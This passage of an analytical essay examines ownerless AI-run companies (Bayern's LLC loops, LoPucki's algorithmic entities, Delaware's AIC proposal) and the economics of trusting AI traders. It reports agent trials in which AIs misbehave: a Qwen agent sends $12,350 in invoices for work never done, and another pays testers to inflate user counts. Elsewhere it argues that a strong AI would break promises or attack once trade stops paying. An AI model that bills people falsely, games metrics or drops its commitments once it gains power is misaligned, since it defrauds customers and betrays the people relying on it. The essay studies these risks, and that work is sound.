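A variant avoids the question of whether an LLC can exist without members. The founder creates two LLCs run by the same software, makes each the sole member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, as the statutes seem to require, but no human owns either company, even indirectly. Corporate law has long restricted such loops because managers could use them to stay in power. In Delaware, for example, a company cannot vote the shares it holds in a corporation that controls it. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

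Humans could also remain as members without real power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven members could therefore block a change, and the founder pays 20 to promise to vote no. Bayern thinks four supporters of the project could in practice get the same result by requiring unanimous consent and promising each other not to interfere. This version is probably the hardest to attack in court, since companies often require large majorities, but it lasts only as long as the members keep their promises.

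### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and Scherer infers that a company without members is no longer an LLC. He also points out that the statutes are written on the assumption that members or managers will run the company, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control.

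Bayern answers that definitions explain how a statute uses its words and shouldn't override its rules. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law describes when an LLC can survive without members. The pronoun is weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies for decades, in New York and elsewhere.

The rules on dissolution matter more than the definitions. Under the uniform LLC act, a model that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is a default the operating agreement can change. The act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change, and this one is not on the list. An official comment from 2013 supports this reading. Virginia's statute even lets an LLC start with no members and sets no default deadline for finding any.

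Bayern has the better argument on the wording in states that follow the uniform act. The argument is weaker in New York, where the exceptions show only that an LLC can survive for a while without members. Virginia's rule is useful for "shelf" companies, which are set up in advance for later sale. Bayern concedes that these differ from a company meant never to have an owner.

Even if Scherer is right, the dissolved company could still own property and sue during a winding-up period, which can last for years. Bayern suggests that the software could even manage this process. But a dissolved company is supposed to settle its affairs, so a paperclip maximizer would lose most of the benefit of having one. It could sell its remaining clips and pay for wire it had already bought, but it could hardly justify buying more.

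Scherer also objects, more broadly, that the result is absurd and that courts avoid reading statutes in absurd ways. Bayern replies that a court would face the question only after the company had been trading for some time. In one example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot controls the LLC. They haven't lost anything, so it is unclear what they could sue for. If the court cancelled the sale, it would have to decide whether the seller got the house back and also kept the money.

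This answer is convincing when nobody has been harmed, but it would be harder to defend if Clipworks owed a supplier $20,000 for wire. A court could find that the founder had never really given up control, or that she had set up an underfunded company to avoid its debts, and make her pay. It could do so without undoing any sales or deciding whether software can run a company. American courts occasionally make the owners of ordinary companies pay on such grounds. To be safe, a founder would have to leave plenty of money in Clipworks before withdrawing, and would then have no right to get it back.

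### Possible and dangerous

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company in which software makes the decisions and no human is in control. He doubts that an LLC can exist without members, but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work.

LoPucki also thinks that ordinary corporations could be algorithmic entities. Bayern had ruled this out, reasoning that a corporation needs a board of human directors. To test this, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose charter replaced the board with an LLC. The state accepted the charter and later an annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as being in good standing. This is decent evidence of what Delaware's filing office will accept, but a judge might look more closely, especially if the company owed somebody money.

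LoPucki and Bayern disagree about whether such companies are dangerous. Bayern sees little extra risk, because an AI can do nearly all the same things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that a human collaborator also restrains the AI. Almost anyone would refuse to do certain things, and many people would stop sooner for fear of prison or their friends' disapproval, while software may have no such limits.

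LoPucki is right that nobody can jail an algorithmic entity, but fines could still influence it. If Clipworks can make clips for $0.002 each, a $20,000 fine would leave a maximizer with 10 million fewer paperclips. LoPucki says outsiders cannot deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he allows that they might deter it from particular ways of pursuing them. That might be enough to keep a paperclip maker paying its bills, at least while breaking the law would mean fewer clips than obeying it.

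The argument about copying is stronger. Software can quickly form another company and run a copy of itself there, whereas a human-controlled firm that wants to expand has to find another trustworthy manager. LoPucki gives the example of ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in all ten would, on average, survive in one. But if the ten decisions were independent, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten banned it. In practice, one well-publicized disaster could lead all of them to ban it.

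LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest helps most. But a company is most useful for honest business, since a criminal program can operate longer without one. He connects the two through money laundering, in which criminals use companies to make their income look legitimate. A maximizer that could buy wire openly would have less need for crime.

### States that sell company charters

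Bayern has suggested that a legislature could easily forbid algorithmic entities. LoPucki thinks a ban is close to impossible, because governments compete for the fees that companies pay them. A company can form in one state or country and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it formed continues to govern its internal affairs. A founder therefore needs only one state to allow algorithmic entities. If Virginia did, the founder could set up Clipworks there and sell clips in Ohio despite an Ohio ban on such entities.

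Delaware has the most to lose from strict rules. In 2004, company fees and taxes provided about 27% of its budget. They now bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of all revenue, from over 2 million companies, according to Spotlight Delaware. That averages roughly $1,000 per company.

A ban would also be hard to enforce if nobody knew who was behind each company. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to help set up an anonymous company, and almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification. He was pessimistic about a bill that would have made American companies report their human owners, and cited an estimate that an earlier version had a 1% chance of passing. Congress later passed a similar law, which took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

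States have created company forms that give software a formal role. They intended these forms mainly for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that record votes on a blockchain and use programs there to carry out the results. Vermont's 2018 law lets an LLC use blockchain technology for its governance "in whole or in part". Wyoming created a DAO form in 2021, and its original law allowed management by algorithm only if somebody could still update the software.

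A DAO normally has human members who vote, so this form doesn't by itself put an AI in charge. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a proposed "AI DAO LLC" that would produce inventions, much like Stephen Thaler's DABUS, and warns that differing rules make its viability uncertain. The company could own patents, but most countries would still require a human inventor.

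Delaware is considering a type of company designed for AI. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) sets out a plan for the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would manage from day to day. Each AIC would have one member, a human or a company, that must give it enough capital. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if it failed to do so or used the AIC for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. It could not engage in banking, officials could suspend it, and the program would end after 30 months.

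These terms are stricter than those for an ordinary LLC, which counts against the idea that competition leads only to weaker rules. But the new form would be optional, and a founder who disliked the log could try Bayern's method instead. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, has told a state commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Her co-author, John Nay, runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project with the state. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) calls this arrangement the catch. Jenkins (2026) objects to protecting the owners of a dangerous AI from liability at all, and reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the protection would work.

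As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill. Argentina has proposed a company form of its own. Ohio's pending bill, by contrast, would stop AI from leading a business. LoPucki therefore seems wrong that competition makes such regulation virtually impossible, but right that a ban in one state would mostly send founders to another.

### Manfred's company

Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because the process has various "human touches" built in, according to Government Technology. In May 2026, software developer Justice Conder announced that an AI agent named Manfred had started an LLC. Manfred came from ClawBank, a project Conder had built through Fraction Software LLC, a company in Kent, Ohio.

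According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred formed an LLC in Ohio and applied online for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), which the Internal Revenue Service uses to identify a business. It received the number within seconds. Manfred then opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a digital wallet, and it was due to begin trading cryptocurrency by the end of the month. Conder said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation". Gadget Review treats this statement as a claim.

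State records could confirm that Manfred's company existed, but not that Manfred had formed it alone or controlled it. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021), "one or more persons" must sign the document that creates an LLC. The document must give the company's name and the name and address of a statutory agent, who receives legal papers for the company and must accept the job in writing. It doesn't have to list the members or say who filled in the form.

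Manfred also could not be one of the "persons" who sign. If it submitted the form, the law would most naturally treat the filing as the act of the human or company using Manfred, as with a contract made by software.

The tax number (EIN) is better evidence that a human was involved. Since May 2019, an EIN application has had to name an individual as the "responsible party", generally the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The IRS (2019) announced this rule to improve security and transparency. The responsible party must have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, and Manfred could have neither. *IRS Revises EIN Application Policy*, a note by the law firm BCLP, says the responsible party must be "a natural person", meaning a human. According to Connecticut's *IRS Information*, a nominee who acts in name only doesn't qualify, and an individual with authority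 to bind the company must sign the application.

If the application followed these rules, it gave a human's name and tax number, probably Conder's. Manfred may well have completed and submitted the forms, which is a real achievement for software, but an agent that collects a founder's details for doola does much of the same work. The main differences are who started the process and how much a human supervised it, and the forms don't record either. Conder's account of a later deal between two ClawBank agents suggests how he divides the work with them. He told Unchained that he had given them one goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something", and the agents chose to trade a logo.

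Manfred's LLC is therefore probably an ordinary company with an AI as its de facto manager, not an algorithmic entity. The same tax rule would cause more trouble for Bayern's construction. Before 2019 a company could use its own EIN to apply for another, but now the two LLCs that own each other could not name each other as responsible parties. A founder could name herself while she was still a member, but after she withdrew, Clipworks would have 60 days to tell the IRS who had replaced her, and it would have no human to name. Its EIN would probably keep working until somebody checked, but a bank reviewing the account would also want to know which human was in charge.

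## Why anyone would trade with an AI

A discount chain thinking of buying paperclips from an AI faces three separate risks. The AI might be unable to deliver, perhaps because it has misjudged its machines or run out of wire. It might be able to deliver but prefer to keep the money without doing so. And if the clips never come, for whatever reason, the chain might get nothing back.

The first worry shrinks as AIs become more capable, and the chain can check it cheaply by ordering a sample. A sample is much less useful for the second worry, because it shows how the AI behaves when little is at stake. Some agents have been dishonest in trials. Buyers deal with human strangers all the time and seldom have to think hard about their honesty, because a court can make the stranger pay.

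An AI with no principal is weakest on this third point. It owns nothing a court could seize, and nobody can put it in prison. It may also be hard to find. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whether an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself is then one agent or eighteen. If one copy took the chain's money, the chain might find that this copy no longer existed and the others were trading under new names. A company that guaranteed the order would solve much of this, because assets held in a company's name can be legally confiscated (*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

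### Who goes first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a simple game to show why trade is difficult without a court. A buyer and a seller each decide whether to keep their side of a bargain. If both do, each gets 3 units of value, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each side is better off cheating whatever the other does, so no trade takes place, even though both would have gained from it. If a court makes a party that breaks the bargain pay compensation, that party gets 2 instead of 5, and both sides do best by keeping the bargain.

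An AI has the same problem in reverse, because people can break their promises to it without penalty. It has as much reason to ask for payment first as the chain has to ask for delivery first. They could exchange a box of clips for cash on the spot, but that wouldn't work for an order that takes two months to fill. Salib and Goldstein note that relying on simultaneous exchange severely limits the bargains people can make.

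### The buyer's test

Suppose the AI insists on payment in advance. Let P be the price, V what the goods are worth to the chain, p the probability that they arrive, and R what the chain recovers if they don't. The chain should accept if

pV + (1 − p)R ≥ P.

If R is less than V, this is the same as requiring p to be at least (P − R)/(V − R). Suppose the order is worth $12,000 to the chain and costs $10,000.

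| Recovered if the clips never arrive | Lowest acceptable chance of delivery |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% |
| $6,000 | 67% |
| $9,800 | 9% |
| $10,000 (full escrow) | Any |

If the chain can't recover its money, it loses $10,000 on a failed delivery and gains $2,000 on a good one, so it needs five good deliveries to make up for each failure. It has little reason to expect that reliability from a seller it knows nothing about.

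An honest AI can also lose business because of dishonest ones. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a used car that costs $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and only the seller knows which. Paying $8,000 makes sense only if at least 80% of such cars work. If only 70% do, the buyer should pay no more than $7,000, but at that price some owners of good cars will keep them, so a smaller share of the cars for sale will work.

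Escrow avoids this problem. The chain gets its $10,000 back if the clips never arrive or fail inspection, so it doesn't need to judge whether the AI is trustworthy. In practice it would still pay a fee and lose some time. If these came to $200 when the clips failed to arrive, the third row of the table would apply, and a 9% chance of delivery would be enough to justify the trade.

Escrow is harder on the AI, which has to buy wire and pay for freight before it receives any money. If filling the order costs $8,000, the AI needs to have that much or borrow it. Splitting the order into ten deliveries, each paid for separately, would cut this to $800, which Clippy's $1,000 would have covered.

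Someone also has to judge whether the paperclips are good enough. A program can hold digital tokens and release them automatically, but it can't inspect a shipment, so a physical order needs a human inspector or some other check that both sides trust. Escrow suits work that a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a set of tests. An escrow company would probably also want to know whom it was paying.

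### The seller's test

The probability of delivery is partly up to the AI. Suppose that the chain places the same order every quarter. Let π be the AI's profit per quarter, G what it gains by cheating once, and K a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a dollar of next quarter's profit is worth to the AI today. If the chain stops buying from a cheat, the AI loses all its future profits, worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which add up to δπ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

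G ≤ K + δπ/(1 − δ).

In the example, the AI receives $10,000 and spends $8,000 filling the order, so its profit is $2,000. It would gain an extra $8,000 by taking the money and sending nothing. Without a deposit, it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.8. A $6,000 deposit lowers this threshold to 0.5, and an $8,000 deposit leaves the AI no reason to cheat even if it puts no value on the future. If the chain receives the forfeited $6,000, the deposit also lowers the chance of delivery the chain needs from 83% to 67%.

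A paperclip maximizer would value a clip made next year as much as one made today, but if it could earn 25% a quarter by buying more machines, a dollar next quarter would be worth only 80 cents to it now, which is right at the limit. The discount factor, δ, also has to allow for the chance that there won't be a next quarter. If the AI expected a 30% chance each quarter of being switched off, δ could be no higher than 0.7. Its future trade would then be worth about $4,700, so it would do better to take the $8,000. For a similar reason, Salib and Goldstein doubt that threats of punishment would have much effect on AIs that already expect humans to turn them off.

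The deposit that Clippy offered a potential host against missing metal objects does fairly well on this test. If the deposit were $3,000 and the copper in the walls would sell for $50, Clippy would lose far more than it gained by tearing out the wiring, so the deposit should deter it. But if rewiring the house cost $10,000, the deposit would not fully compensate the host.

The deposit would also have been a risk for Clippy, because the host could have hidden a frying pan and kept the $3,000, and Clippy had no way to sue her. They would have needed somebody neutral to hold the money and decide what had happened to the pan.

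### When names are cheap

Without a deposit, the AI's only reason to be honest is to protect the reputation on which its future trade depends. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats reputation as future income that an agent gives up if it cheats, and concludes that reputation alone may not be enough when an agent can easily replace its identity.

An AI that cheats and then reopens under a new name loses only the cost of the change, C. When C is smaller than the future profits, it replaces them in the condition, which becomes G ≤ K + C. Suppose that a new name costs $100 and that the AI has to sell at cost for two quarters to attract customers. C is then about $4,100, which is less than the $8,000 the AI gains by cheating, so without a deposit it would cheat no matter how patient it was. The buyer should also lower their estimate of p, because a seller with no bad reviews may just be new. A deposit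 or an escrow payment still works, because changing names doesn't release the money.

Good reviews may not mean much either. *AgentValve* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries where AI agents can list themselves and rate one another. It has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. The median network fee for posting a record that can distort a score was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, another blockchain. At the Ethereum price, a thousand fake reviews would cost $55 in fees. *AgentValve* warns that such a score does not limit how much a buyer who relies on it could lose.

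Payments are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) builds ratings from 157 days of payments by AI agents. Roughly, a seller gets some credit with the chain if its customers also buy from a seller the chain has used. In one version, the amount of money paid along each link limits the credit. An AI could invent a thousand customers, but they would help little unless they spent real money with sellers the chain already used. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. Manipulating the ratings was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that compares buyers with similar habits.

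These results come from very small purchases. The 66 million payments totaled $6.1 million, or about 9 cents each. A rating that is too expensive to fake for a 9-cent purchase could still be worth faking for a $10,000 order. The AI could also earn its rating honestly, with ten thousand sales worth about $900 in total, and then cheat on the first large order. A cautious buyer would look at the size of a seller's past sales as well as their number, and ask the seller for a deposit when an order was much bigger than any of them.

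### A moon's worth of paperclips

In Clippy's contract with Kevin, the AI was the buyer and agreed to pay first. Kevin promised to provide 10^20 kilograms of paperclips, about 1/60,000 of Earth's mass, in about 50 years. In return, Clippy agreed to pay $50,000 within two years. Clippy's reported $1,000 gift to the Singularity Institute was the first installment. Clippy then put the remaining price at $48,677.50, apparently crediting itself with two years' interest at 15%.

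The contract easily passes the buyer's test. At the average import price for 2021, $50,000 would buy about 14 million clips, weighing 10 tonnes. Even if Clippy could recover nothing should Kevin break his promise, the promise was a better deal than buying those clips as long as Kevin had at least one chance in ten million billion of keeping it.

This shows a weakness in the test more than a strength in the contract. A seller who doesn't expect to deliver can promise any amount, so a buyer has to lower p as the promise grows. Clippy didn't seem to do this. It later offered Kevin $2,000 for 6 × 10^26 kilograms within 20 years, slightly more than the mass of Saturn. Kevin refused, but another user accepted. When people objected that this was dishonest, the user asked how he was lying and Kevin was not. Kevin answered that both might be sincere, but that a commitment means something only if it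 is realistic. The user then withdrew. Kevin's own promise was hardly realistic either, since the world's steelworks would need more than 50 million years at their present rate to make the steel he had promised.

Kevin does badly on the seller's test. By not delivering, he would save the cost of the steel, which at the wire price assumed earlier is about $1.5 × 10^20, over a million times what the world economy produces in a year. He had put down no deposit, the contract promised him no further business, and Clippy couldn't sue him. Paying in installments didn't help Clippy much, because the last one was due 48 years before the clips were. Kevin would probably deliver only if technology made steel almost free, or if he cared enough about keeping his word. Clippy was therefore relying on Kevin's values, much as its potential host would have had to rely on Clippy's without a deposit.

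A smaller contract would have served Clippy better. Years later, a reader jokingly asked Kevin whether he had made the first 10^4 kilograms (10 tonnes) of paperclips yet. That is about how much $50,000 could have bought, and Clippy could have paid on delivery.

Kevin had once thought it ridiculous to play along with a machine that would prefer to turn everyone into paperclips, but he wrote that the contract with Clippy had changed his mind.

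### Until it no longer needs to

Soares argues that a paperclip maximizer cooperates only to get more paperclips and does not value cooperation itself. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with human honor, which probably evolved because a good reputation was useful, but which often keeps people honest even when they would gain by cheating. An AI could get the same benefits by keeping its promises only while doing so was useful. In a game that both players know will last ten rounds, a player gains by cheating in the tenth, when the other can no longer retaliate. The article compares this to European powers breaking treaties with Native American nations that could no longer resist.

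The seller's test gives the same answer. As the AI grows stronger, its gain from cheating might rise from $8,000 to the value of a steelworks. Future profits would matter less to it, because it could take what it had been buying. Years of honest trading would be weak evidence that it wouldn't cheat, since an AI that planned to cheat later would also trade honestly now.

People could trust an AI more easily if they could look inside it and see what it was going to do. Researchers at the institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work designed a program called FairBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. They proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. But nobody can read a modern AI this way, let alone work out what a much smarter version of it would decide. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep their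 deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people, but doubts that a weaker AI's promise would bind the stronger AI it became.

The objection has little force against small, fully secured trades. If the whole price is in escrow, the chain can accept the order even if it is certain that the AI would cheat given the chance. The 2010 LessWrong comment *Would you be open to help working through the problem?* similarly said that exchanges with Clippy could benefit both sides in the short term. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds that the AI will trade with people if guarantees already protect them, but that trade itself doesn't provide any protection.

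Salib and Goldstein agree that a court could not enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow humanity, because if the AI broke it, there might be no court left. But they think a long series of small, enforceable trades could give the AI a reason to keep the peace. In their model, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3, so 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack.

This calculation leaves out discounting. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, and the AI does better to attack. They also accept that trade would give no protection against an AI that could win while losing almost nothing, though they think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful.

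Even a fully secured trade protects the chain only against problems it can find before it releases the money. The chain can easily spot brittle clips, but if it bought stock-control software from the same AI, a hidden flaw could cost it far more than the price, and the AI would already have been paid. Escrow also doesn't protect anyone outside the trade. The AI makes $2,000 on each order of clips and can spend it on becoming stronger. The chain has no reason to consider this when it compares $12,000 worth of clips with a price of $10,000.

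## What happened when AI agents tried to earn money

Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents money or goods and told them to trade. None of the agents traded in its own name; humans or companies always supplied the accounts. The trials are therefore poor evidence on whether an AI could get an account for itself, though better evidence on what it does once it has one.

An agent can fail to earn money because it lacks access, for example when a website blocks automated visitors, or because it makes bad decisions even with the access it needs. It can also lose income by being dishonest, if customers or the people running it find out. Refusing to do something profitable can lose it income too, though it is sometimes right to refuse.

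### A shop in the lunchroom

For about a month in 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checking out. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the office messaging system to deal with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees.

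The agent's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine, but it legally owned nothing. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work for an hourly fee. It also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent wasn't told this. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app. So before the agent made any decisions, it already had a supplier, a workforce, a way to take payment and a building full of customers.

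It lost money anyway, mostly through bad decisions. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost the agent $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, giving up a profit of about $85. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. The shop's value fell most sharply after the agent bought many metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, and priced them below cost.

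The agent also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. A shop that gives every customer 25% off has to mark up its goods by a third to break even. When someone pointed out that employees made up about 99% of its customers, the agent agreed and said it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. The shop had a real account, so this was a failure of competence, but the effect on the shop would have been much the same as having no account.

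On March 31, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It also claimed to have signed its contract with the company in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fools' Day. Anthropic does not know what caused this. An outside supplier who heard these claims would have had good reason to ask for payment in advance.

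The agent rightly refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances.

### Better tools and a manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but had not trained them to run a shop.

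Much of the improvement came from ordinary office tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers and compare suppliers' prices on the web. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering goods, which protected the shop against customers who changed their minds. Anthropic made the agent check costs and delivery times before it gave a quote for a new product. Its prices and quoted delivery times increased, but both became more realistic.

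A less successful addition was a second agent, "Seymour Cash", which served as chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also made an arithmetic error in one message, which gave the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, or $63.55 too small. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so the manager had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

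Neither agent knew much about the law. An employee proposed a contract to fix the price now for onions in January. The agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price changed. They stopped when a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. After reports of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

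These slips cost nothing because colleagues caught them. Anthropic also gave the agent no means of payment, so a human had to approve each purchase. Andon Labs still stocked the shelves and bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell metal cubes at a profit. By then, customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which helped.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested AI agents by having them run a business in the newsroom, starting with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the AI shopkeeper ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the venture ended in financial ruin.

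Even when the agents did well, they brought in little money. Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines by August 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, before subtracting the cost of the goods.

### Haggling for colleagues

Agents did much better at trading when somebody else owned the goods. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking the employee first. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $21.50 each. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its employee already owned. The employees exchanged the goods in person afterwards.

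The agents here faced almost none of the usual difficulties of trade. The employees owned the goods and kept the proceeds. They all worked for the same company, which had promised that the exchanges would take place, so no agent had to consider whether the other side would deliver.

One employee let her agent buy itself a present for less than $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

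Anthropic also ran parallel markets, in which no goods changed hands, to compare Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

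Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, and of 28 people who had tried both, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A capable AI could therefore earn more from each deal without its customers feeling cheated. It could also charge for its help, since 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. But much of a better negotiator's gain comes at the other side's expense. Opus agents got $24.18 on average when selling to Haiku agents, compared with $18.63 when selling to other Opus agents, so the advantage would shrink if everyone used the better model.

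### An app, $350 and one day

Agents in the office trials already had customers. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs, a firm that publishes experiments on AI agents, tested what happens when an agent has to find its own. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had 24 hours to grow a simple iPhone app that already had 61 users. Bottleneck supplied the app, a computer, an email address, $250 in a Meow account and a virtual payment card with another $100. The Meow account presumably belonged to Bottleneck or another company.

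The agent found several things to improve in the app but decided that it needed customers more. Trying to reach them took up most of the day. It failed to post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and ran into login errors when it tried to buy ads from Apple and Meta. It then wrote to the founder of a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome, who gave it permission to promote the app there, but a check for automated visitors stopped it from posting. The agent asked the founder to post on its behalf, and he agreed, so it had found an unpaid intermediary within a few hours by sending polite emails.

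The agent found spending money almost as hard as earning it. A fault in Meow's system kept it from seeing the security code on its card. When its connection to the second card expired, it logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer but didn't have the login details. Most of these payment failures were access problems, though a more careful agent would have used the right email address. The agent also didn't notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash.

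The attempted purchase was dishonest. The agent tried to pay 50 people to test the app, which would raise the number of users, and it set up the campaign to encourage these testers to buy a subscription. The business would in effect have been paying its own customers. The agent also sent a great many emails to people who had tried earlier versions of the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting at a discounted $4.99 a year and ending by giving the app away.

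The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck reported a loss of $447 in its headline, although the agent's cash had fallen by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. The drop matches the price of the 50 testers exactly. The remaining $347.50 was probably the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck included that cost when it calculated the losses in its next trial. The model processed about 321 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, so the cost would be roughly $1.08 per million.

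If so, running the agent cost three and a half times as much as everything it bought. A company that employs an agent may treat this as a small expense, but an AI with no principal would have to earn enough to pay for its own computing.

### Seven agents, no customers

Bottleneck then repeated the experiment with seven models from different companies. It gave each one $300 and 72 hours, and told it to make as much money as it could. The agents again had Meow accounts, as well as accounts at the payment company Stripe and browsing tools that websites were less likely to block. This time they had no existing business, so each agent had to think of something to sell.

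Better access did not help. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents earned nothing except $5 that one of them paid itself. Together they attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their cash fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Running the models cost about another $2,800, or roughly $400 an agent, so computing alone would have used up each agent's starting money.

Most of the agents paused themselves for most of the three days. One, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours in a row. It is hard to say whether these pauses reflected poor judgment or something closer to refusal. Waiting can be reasonable for a business that expects replies to its offers, but not for one with only three days to operate and no customers.

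The agents that did work chose services that cost little to supply but are hard to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite résumés. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and emailed them so often that one person publicly complained of getting about three a day. Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, sold audits of publicly available computer code. It had some success with free samples, and one developer recommended the service online in return for an audit.

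None of this produced a paying customer, and email companies began to limit the agents' messages. The Qwen agent then sent 50 invoices to people who had not ordered anything, for work it had not done. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totalled $12,350. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok sent invoices for another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it found out, and cancelled all the invoices.

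The $12,431 total therefore measures misconduct, not income. The recipients owed nothing because they had never agreed to buy anything. But busy firms sometimes pay bills without checking them, and one payment of the Qwen agent's average invoice, $247, would have made it by far the highest-earning business in the trial. The victim would then have had to look for the company behind the account.

### The simulated vending machine

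AI agents earn far more in Andon Labs' simulated shop, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model works for an imaginary company that already has an email address, a storeroom, a bank balance and a place for the machine, which costs $2 a day. Suppliers may overcharge the model or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds, but nobody asks the model to prove its identity.

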